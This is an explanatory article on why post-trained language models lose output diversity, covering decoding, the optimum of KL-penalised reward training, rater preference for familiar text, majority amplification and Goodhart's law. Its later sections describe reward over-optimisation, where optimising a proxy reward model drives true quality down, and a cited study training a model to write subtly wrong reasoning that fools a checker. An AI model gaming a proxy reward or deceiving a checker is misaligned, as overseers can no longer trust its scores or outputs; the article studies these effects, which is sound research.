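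*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested searches for probable answers without computing exact modes. It compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, a more probable answer was usually more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except the mathematics one. Changing the methods' settings to get more probable answers did not reliably improve accuracy.

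The problem may lie more in the scoring than in the search. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), when the search scored outputs by the model's own likelihood, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered two others' by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points. With the same search but a separate model scoring the reasoning, all three improved by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

Errors in learning matter as well. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, studied models that write out long chains of reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got stuck in a loop in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the 32-billion-parameter model it had learned from. Both used greedy decoding, so the search alone can't explain the difference.

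Their explanation starts from how likelihood training spreads probability across options a model can't tell apart. Suppose that in the training text the correct next step follows 70% of the time and a restatement of a known fact 30% of the time. A model that can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones does best by giving each of the five 14%, while the restatement keeps its 30%. Greedy decoding then chooses the restatement every time, even though the five steps have a combined probability of 70%. The same arithmetic could favour a vague word over an exact one when a model is unsure which exact word is right. Sampling would produce an exact word more often, but often the wrong one.

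### Why this explains less about assistants

Beam search with small beams remains common in machine translation, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026). Assistants usually sample instead, and Pipis and colleagues report that most providers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. Searching for the most likely output is therefore unlikely to be the main reason chatbots write blandly.

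Switching from search to plain sampling can't restore the variety of human text in an assistant, because post-training has changed the distribution it samples from. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next-token options in Llama models before and after post-training. Post-training typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. An effective 1.2 options is about as much uncertainty as a choice between two words with probabilities of 96% and 4%, so sampling nearly always gives the same word as greedy decoding.

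## The view that reward training aims at a narrow set of outputs

One explanation for the narrowing that Yang and colleagues measured is that reinforcement learning, a major part of post-training, has a narrow target by design. The model writes many outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

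### Maximising reward alone

In its simplest form, this training maximises the average reward of the model's outputs:

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y)

Here q(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to output y, and R(y) is that output's reward. Moving probability from any output to a higher-scoring one always raises the average reward, so the average is highest when the model produces the best output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible output. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good, as long as no other output gets any.

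They also listed earlier studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and dialogue in which maximising reward had made text less fluent and less varied. They conceded that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may only want the best one. But they argued that keeping a full distribution provides a measure of the model's uncertainty and allows methods like MBR decoding, which need many different samples.

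### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before reward training:

J(q) = Σ q(y) R(y) − β KL(q‖p)

The reference model is p, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since q comes first, this is the reverse KL.

The best possible q has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives:

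J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / (p(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The quantity p(y) exp(R(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all outputs, so we divide it by its total, Z, to get a proper distribution:

q*(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the line above gives:

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖q*)

Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions are the same. So J is highest when q = q*. For each output, q* is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

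Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior belief, the reward as evidence and q* as the updated belief. They argue that this is why the penalty preserves the reference model's variety. How much it preserves depends heavily on β, as the soup example shows if we add some invented rewards:

| Next word | Reward | Reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
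|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 50% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 0.05% |
| hot | 0.7 | 30% | 27.8% | 12.3% | 0.000001% |
| salty | 0.8 | 15% | 15.4% | 16.7% | 0.01% |
| briny | 0.9 | 5% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 99.94% |

With a weak penalty, one word gets nearly all the probability, and in this example that word was originally the rarest. Reward training narrows the distribution around the outputs that score highest, whether or not they were common before.

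### The ratio between two outputs

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the optimum by comparing two outputs, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves:

q*(a) / q*(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

If the reference model gives a and b the same probability and a's reward is higher by 0.1, then at the optimum with β = 0.1, a is 2.7 times as likely as b. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. A learned reward model could easily score two equally good stories 0.1 apart, and at this setting the optimal model would almost never produce the lower-scoring one.

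If a and b have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Automatic checks usually give every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0, so this applies to any two correct answers. If one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another before training, it is still 15 times as likely at the optimum, although both may have gained probability from the wrong answers.

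Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target diverse only if every high-reward output has a high probability, so a lopsided reference model fails that test from the start. Korbak and colleagues wanted to preserve the original distribution, so the same result is a success by their standard.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β decides which output comes out ahead. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and a rarer one had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two are equally likely at the optimum when:

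β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (−4.05 + 5.95) ≈ 0.13

At β = 0.15, the common output is 1.3 times as likely as the rarer, better one. At β = 0.1, the rarer one is 1.8 times as likely as the common one, and at β = 0.01 it is about 10 billion times as likely. Weakening the penalty can therefore make a rare, high-scoring output more likely than a common one, but only a limited range of settings leaves both with substantial probability. A stronger penalty also leaves more probability on outputs with low rewards.

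Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. If the bonus has strength η, the optimum becomes proportional to:

p(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(R(y)/(β+η))

The exponent on p(y) acts like a temperature above 1. If η equals β, the temperature is 2, and the ratio between two correct answers falls from 15 to about 3.9. The bonus also weakens the effect of the reward, so bad outputs become more likely too.

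All of these results describe the end point of perfect optimisation. Real training runs stop earlier, so a ratio like e¹⁰⁰ shows where training is heading but doesn't measure any actual model.

### Why training can go further than the optimum

In one experiment, though, training removed more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number received a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, so the optimum keeps the reference model's mix of the two. Yet all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely before training.

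Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. They consider a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, and assume that training follows the exact slope of the average reward. If aᵢ is the amount by which outcome i's reward exceeds the current average, then:

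d/dt log(qᵢ / qⱼ) = qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ

The model learns only from outputs it produces, so training reinforces common outcomes more often than rare ones. Each outcome's update is therefore multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so both correct answers are 0.6 above average. But the update is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the common one and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the rare one. If we follow the equation until the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio of the common correct answer to the rare one rises from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

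A rare answer can also become less likely relative to a common one even when its reward is higher. Suppose a common answer has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.8, a rare one has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and all other answers have a reward of 0. The common answer's update is then about 33 times larger than the rare one's.

Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the starting probabilities and rewards determine which outcome dominates. This seems too strong for the second example. As the common answer takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the common answer's advantage disappears, while the rare answer's reward remains 0.2 above average. With exact updates and unlimited time, the rare answer would eventually dominate. But a real run uses a limited number of samples, and once the common answer has taken over, the rare one may almost never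 appear in them.

The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio back towards its original value. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty only opposes the drift and needs careful tuning. When β is small, the penalty has very little effect. In the first example, once wrong answers are almost gone, the drift from 3:1 to 24:1 increases the penalty by about 0.00016 at β = 0.001. Getting one more answer wrong in about 6,000 would lose the same amount of reward. So the formula can give the correct optimum even when training runs end up far from it, which could explain the result with 1 and 2.

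The number of ways to reach an outcome also matters. In another of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a program moved around a grid where 35 paths led to one goal and 7 led to another with the same reward. They trained it with GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and an entropy bonus. The program found both goals early in training but ended up going to the goal with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time. If text behaves similarly, an idea that can be phrased in many ways would have an advantage over one that needs an exact word, even if readers liked both equally.

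### Imperfect models and right-or-wrong rewards

In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) studies rewards that are either 1 or 0. Without a KL penalty, a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that gives every correct answer in its original proportion. Even a tiny penalty breaks this tie. As the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. No other distribution that gives only correct answers is as close to the reference model.

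High accuracy doesn't require a very small β either. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, Dymetman's formula gives an optimal model that is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.11. Some researchers still recommend dropping the penalty when training models to produce long chains of reasoning, because they consider it too conservative. Without the penalty, the objective no longer favours the filtered model over one that repeats a single correct answer.

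A language model may also be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, because it would have to compute at every token how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. It is much easier for the model to always write out one memorised answer.

Dymetman demonstrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match count as correct. The trained model predicts each token from only the previous one, so it has no direct information about the first token when it generates the last. The reference model, which has no such restriction, generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time.

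With β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, which the model can produce by copying the previous token. With β = 0.1, the sequence 000 alone had 97%, and with β = 0.01 it had 99.6%. In the filtered model, the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222 together have about 49% of the probability.

Dymetman attributes this collapse to the model's limits, but those limits explain only part of it. To be always correct, a model that conditions on only one previous token can produce at most three of the nine sequences, so it has to lose the other six. But a mixture of 000, 111 and 222 is also always correct, and it is closer to the reference model than 000 alone, so it scores higher on the training objective. The drop from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took.

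Another of his results supports this. He repeated the experiment with a model that could represent the filtered model exactly, and training with a small β still collapsed. When he started from a solution found with a moderate β, the collapse was much less severe.

Keeping more variety in the restricted model makes it less accurate. The version that best covers the filtered model, as measured by forward KL, is correct about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

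### The dispute over forward and reverse KL

Reward training often makes a model's first answer more accurate while lowering the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for concentrating on the standard reverse KL when trying to fix this, and propose "mass-covering" divergences instead. Dymetman also blames reverse KL for the collapse in his experiment.

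GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, because a model flexible enough to match its target can do so under either direction. They blame the target itself. The rewards, the reference model, β and the type of penalty together determine that target.

Part of the confusion is that reward training involves two divergences. The penalty measures the distance between the trained model and the reference model. The derivation above also showed that training with a reverse KL penalty minimises the reverse KL from the trained model to the target, q*. Replacing the penalty with forward KL, KL(p‖q), changes the target itself to:

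q(y) = β p(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty is not equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target, so the "mass-covering" label may not apply to it. They show that two outputs with equal rewards keep their original ratio under this penalty too. In the abstract of the final version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they write that under common settings both directions of KL tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

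Reward training can target a narrow set of outputs with either a reverse or a forward KL penalty, but the two penalties differ greatly in how much probability they leave for other outputs. Suppose two outputs are equally likely in the reference model and have rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and the penalty weight β is 0.001. The worse output ends up with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ under the reverse KL penalty and 0.5% under the forward KL penalty. In the forward case, a user who drew 600 samples would have a 95% chance of seeing the worse output at least once. The direction of the penalty can therefore matter for rare content even if the model can represent any distribution.

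The remaining disagreement is largely about whether language models are flexible enough. GX-Chen and colleagues consider them flexible. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple checks, no model that writes one token at a time can match the filtered version of its reference model. He says researchers suspect this is true even of checking whether a text contains a particular word. Neither side's example settles the question for large models, because Dymetman's uses a model far more limited than any chatbot and GX-Chen and colleagues' uses a simple list of probabilities.

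Dymetman would also measure divergence from the filtered model, using forward KL. Reverse KL doesn't work with this target because it is infinite for any model that gives wrong answers even a tiny probability. Forward KL is finite, so training could aim at the filtered model directly, although this requires samples from that model or a good approximation to it.

### Outputs that remain possible but never appear

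One objection to this view is that a KL penalty never rules out an output that the reference model could produce, because the exponential in the formula for the optimum is always positive. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* about a model they train to write subtly wrong reasoning steps, and they conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse.

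The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion holds only if mode collapse means that probabilities fall to exactly zero. By that definition, Dymetman's model hasn't collapsed even when it gives the same sequence 99.6% of the time, since the other 26 sequences all keep some probability. Language models give every output some probability even without a KL penalty. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates near the highest rewards as the penalty's strength approaches zero.

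In the paper's experiments, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus each have a strength of 0.01, and the model gets a reward of 1 for an error that fools the checker and 0 for one that the checker catches. Suppose two errors start out equally likely, and one always fools the checker while the other never does. By the formula for the optimum, the first becomes e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as likely as the second.

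Whether a user could ever see the less likely of two outputs depends on the ratio of their probabilities. If two outputs are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.01 makes the better one about 22,000 times as likely as the worse one, and a user would need about 66,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the worse one. At β = 0.001, a computer drawing a billion samples every second since the Big Bang would have had about a one in 60 quadrillion chance of seeing it.

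## The view that human raters prefer familiar text

The formula for the optimum turns a small gap in reward into an enormous gap in probability, but it doesn't explain why two equally good answers would get different rewards. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to the human raters whose judgments supply the rewards. They argue that raters slightly prefer text that feels familiar, and that training magnifies this preference until one answer displaces the rest. In their example, an assistant answers five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about a coffee that got mugged.

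Zhang and colleagues base this view on long-standing findings in psychology. In 1968, Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things simply because they have met them before. Work on processing fluency found that people judge easily understood material to be truer and better. People also tend to scrutinise information less when it fits what they already believe. This research predates AI assistants, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the same biases in ratings of model outputs.

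### A reward that includes familiarity

To train a reward model, developers typically show raters two answers to a prompt and ask which is better. They then fit rewards using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a gap in reward into a chance of winning the comparison:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(b) − R(a)))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a gap of 1 gives the better one 73%.

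*Verbalized Sampling* splits the reward into two parts:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log p(y)

R_true is the answer's real quality, p(y) is the probability that a base model assigns to it, and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. (The paper also includes a noise term, which cancels out because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.) The base model's likelihood stands in for familiarity because the model learned from a vast amount of human text.

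To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. At these values, an answer one standard deviation more likely than its rival would get the higher helpfulness rating 59% or 60% of the time instead of 50%. On all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

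Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a bias like this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a reward estimated perfectly from raters' choices can contain their preference for conventional answers.

### How a slight lean becomes sharpening

Suppose the base model is also the reference model in reward training. Putting the two-part reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

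q*(y) ∝ p(y) exp([R_true(y) + α log p(y)] / β) = p(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(R_true(y)/β)

The second step works because exp(α log p / β) equals p to the power α/β. When several answers tie on quality, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. That leaves the base model's probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β, which sharpens the distribution over whole answers instead of single tokens.

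Suppose a base model gives three equally funny coffee jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5. The fifth powers are 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032, and dividing by their total gives the trained model's probabilities, about 92%, 7% and 1%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the raters in this example would choose the most common joke over the rarest only 59% of the time, but the trained model produces it 98 times as often.

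The rare joke can still be told as often as the most common one if it is good enough that 61% of raters with no preference for familiar text would choose it. If α were zero, 52% would be enough.

It is tempting to put the measured α of 0.57 straight into the exponent, which gives 6.7 at β = 0.1. This is a mistake, because the researchers estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For answers that are all n tokens long, the whole-answer figure is n times the average, so the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βn). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for β in training on human preferences, which would produce these exponents:

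| Length of answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 3.85 |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 1.57 |
| 500 tokens | 1.01 | 1.11 |

If the three jokes are 20 tokens long, the most common one rises from 50% to 55% with the larger β and to 86% with the smaller one. If they were 500-token stories, the percentages would barely change. So the bias measured in HelpSteer may explain repeated jokes better than bland essays. However, an average over tokens could hide a stronger preference about the few tokens that decide what a story is about.

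The derivation also assumes that the reference model is the same base model whose likelihood represents familiarity. In practice, the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), so the two models differ. The optimum is then proportional to the fine-tuned model's probability multiplied by the base model's probability to the power α/β. Familiar answers still gain, but the result is no longer a simple sharpening of either model.

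Raters normally judge answers to one prompt in isolation, so even those with no preference for familiar text would have trouble rewarding variety. A rater who sees the mugging pun once can fairly call it the better joke, but is not asked whether the model should give it every time.

### Familiarity or quality

Two answers can be equally correct while one is rambling or clumsily worded, and a base model will often give that one a lower probability. Even with answers matched on correctness, some of the measured α could therefore be a reasonable preference for clear writing. But if fluent text seems truer, raters may have given familiar answers higher correctness scores than they deserved, and matching on those scores would hide part of the bias.

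A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* makes the psychological explanation less certain. The researchers took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and counted how often five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability. For summaries compared by people, this happened 51.6–56.4% of the time. For UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4, the figure was 57.5–60.2%. GPT-4 has not had a person's lifetime of repeated exposure to familiar text, though it may have picked up human tastes from its training. Likely answers may also often be better, which the test can't rule out because it made no adjustment for correctness. The datasets cover different tasks, so the higher figure doesn't prove that GPT-4 has the stronger bias.

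Another worry is that a base model's likelihood might reflect that model's own style more than what people find familiar. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined a related problem in reward models by measuring how much more likely an answer was under one language model than under a panel of others. This difference accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for individual models. The similar estimates of α from Llama and GLM also suggest that the HelpSteer result isn't specific to one model.

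*Verbalized Sampling* therefore gives good evidence that preference data favour likely text, but weaker evidence that this is because people like what is familiar. The reason for the preference doesn't matter for the sharpening if the answers are equally good, but if the likelier ones are better, some of the variety was worth losing.

### How one reward amplifies a majority

Raters also disagree with each other, but a single reward has to represent all their preferences. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another, the odds are 4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferred answer a reward higher by log 4. If the reference model assigns both answers the same probability, the optimal model favours the preferred answer by odds of 4 to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues work through the case of β = 0.1, where the odds are 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one, so the trained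 model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

A slim majority of raters can be enough to make a model almost stop using a word. If 55% of raters prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal model at β = 0.1 uses the preferred word 88% of the time. At β = 0.01, it uses the other word about once in 500 million times.

The claim that reward training amplifies majority preferences became prominent in 2024 through two papers, which attribute the problem to different stages. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the optimisation. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for reward training on people's preferences.) They show that the trained model can misrepresent the population even when the reward captures its preferences perfectly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the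 extreme case, in which minority preferences virtually disappear.

Xiao and colleagues focus on the reference model. At β = 1, the optimal model reproduces the raters' split only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability. If the reference model makes one answer 99 times as likely as the other, and 70% of raters prefer the other, the optimal model still gives the less popular answer 98% of the time. A large β therefore keeps the optimal model close to the reference model's probabilities, while a small one exaggerates the majority's preference. When they compared pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one a far higher probability than the other, perhaps partly because the answers differed in length.

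Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that the problem starts earlier, when developers fit one reward to people with different tastes. An 80/20 split in raters' choices could mean that everyone has the same mild preference or that a fifth of them firmly disagree with the rest, and a single reward can't distinguish the two. The researchers had GPT-4 play raters from two groups and trained reward models on the combined choices. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, worse than guessing, while accuracy for the first was 72%.

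More recent work has used ratings from real people. *MixDPO* (2026) trained a small Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum. On two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, the model tended to separate chosen from rejected answers less clearly for education groups that had supplied fewer comparisons. This fits the majority account, but a group with less data is also harder to learn from, even if its preferences match everyone else's.

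*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that people often rated different answers to an open-ended question similarly on average, while reward models gave those answers diverging scores. The reward models also matched human ratings less well where raters disagreed. A reward model can therefore score one answer above another when their average human ratings are similar, and in those cases the gap comes from the model, not from a majority of raters.

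Amplifying the majority's preference isn't always harmful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be random error. If so, amplifying the majority's choice works like taking a vote, and removes mistakes as well as minority tastes.

Voting only helps, however, if raters' errors don't all favour the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets were systematically biased in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A preference for familiar text would be another shared bias, so adding more raters who have it would make the majority look firmer without making it more accurate.

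### Narrowing without human raters

Raters' taste isn't the only reason models lose variety, since variety also falls in training that doesn't use raters' judgments. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training. The reasoning version lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning on answers from two other models, before it was trained on any preference data.

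The later preference stage didn't depend on human raters either. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers built many of the preference pairs by labelling a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's answer as worse. GPT models judged some of the other pairs. Karouzos and colleagues found that this stage still removed a good deal of variety from the version of Olmo that answers without reasoning first.

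Human raters' preference for familiar text might still have reached Olmo indirectly, because the models that wrote and judged this data had probably learned from human preferences. The GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback make that plausible. But supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model for other reasons. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and to forgetting of prior knowledge.

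Some repeated content comes directly from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an open model that kept writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno traced this repetition to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data. A model can learn to repeat such content by imitating the stories, whether or not any rater preferred them.

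## Over-optimising an imperfect measure: Goodhart's law and rare content

Favouring familiar text is only one way a reward can differ from what people want. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. Optimising an imperfect reward sometimes suppresses rare content, but it can also fill a model's output with things that used to be extremely rare.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The idea is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*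 (2018) gives the example of a campaign against rats in French colonial Hanoi, which paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. Suppose a reward model scores long answers highly because the longer answers in its training data were usually better:

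| Variant | Why the proxy stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error | The longest answers are partly long for reasons unrelated to quality |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a range where the old relationship fails | Longer is better up to 500 words but not at 5,000 |
| Causal | Changing the proxy directly doesn't change the goal | Good answers are long because they are informative, and padding adds only length |
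| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A company pads its answers to win a contest judged by this score |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since the proxy may work well until optimisation is strong enough to leave the familiar range.

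### The best of 1,000

The regressional variant has simple mathematics. Write V for an output's true value, X for the error in measuring it, and U for the proxy score:

U = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nothing distinguishes V from X except its name, so for any given score they have the same expected value. The two expected values must add up to U, which gives:

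E[V | U] = U/2

Now suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages 3.24. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.6. On average, half of that is error, so the winner is worth about 2.3. Selecting by V directly would give an answer worth about 3.2.

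Selecting by the proxy therefore achieves 71% of the possible gain, which matches the proxy's correlation with the true value. This match holds for bell curves with other amounts of error and for any number of samples, so in this model taking more samples always helps, as long as the correlation is positive. Selection also makes rare, excellent answers much more common. Only one answer in 740 has a true value above 3, but the selected answer does in about one contest in six.

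### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. A manager who estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the manager's disappointment, meaning the chosen project's estimate minus its true value, averages zero or more. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as that of the best project, the one with the highest true value, and its true value is no higher than the best project's. The disappointment is therefore at least as large as the best project's estimate minus its true value, which averages zero.

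In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three projects are all worth nothing and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and with ten projects it averages 1.54. Real differences between the projects reduce the problem. If they are worth −1, 0 and 1, the manager picks the best one 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to an error in their simulation.)

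Their remedy is to combine each estimate with what the manager would have expected beforehand. In the best-of-1,000 example, this means halving every score. This corrects the overestimate of the winner, but the same answer still wins because the order of the scores doesn't change.

Correcting for noise can change how answers rank when some scores are noisier than others. With the same bell curve for true values, a familiar kind of answer that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected true value of 2/1.25, or 1.6. An unusual answer might score 2.5, but if the reward model has seen few like it and the error variance is 1, its expected true value is only 2.5/2, or 1.25. The correction can therefore favour familiar content even when nobody prefers it, because unusual content is harder to score accurately.

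### How over-optimisation looks in experiments

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

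The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and reaches zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Getting from the peak to zero takes many more samples, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which grows slowly with n. If the gold score peaked at n = 100, it would return to its starting level at about n = 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

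Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not give a better gold score at the same KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

Independent bell-curve errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the expected true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

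Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far a given amount of preference data allows optimisation to go. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and sampled up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain in gold score followed a straight line when they plotted it against √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They also prove a ceiling for rewards that follow a bell curve:

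gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

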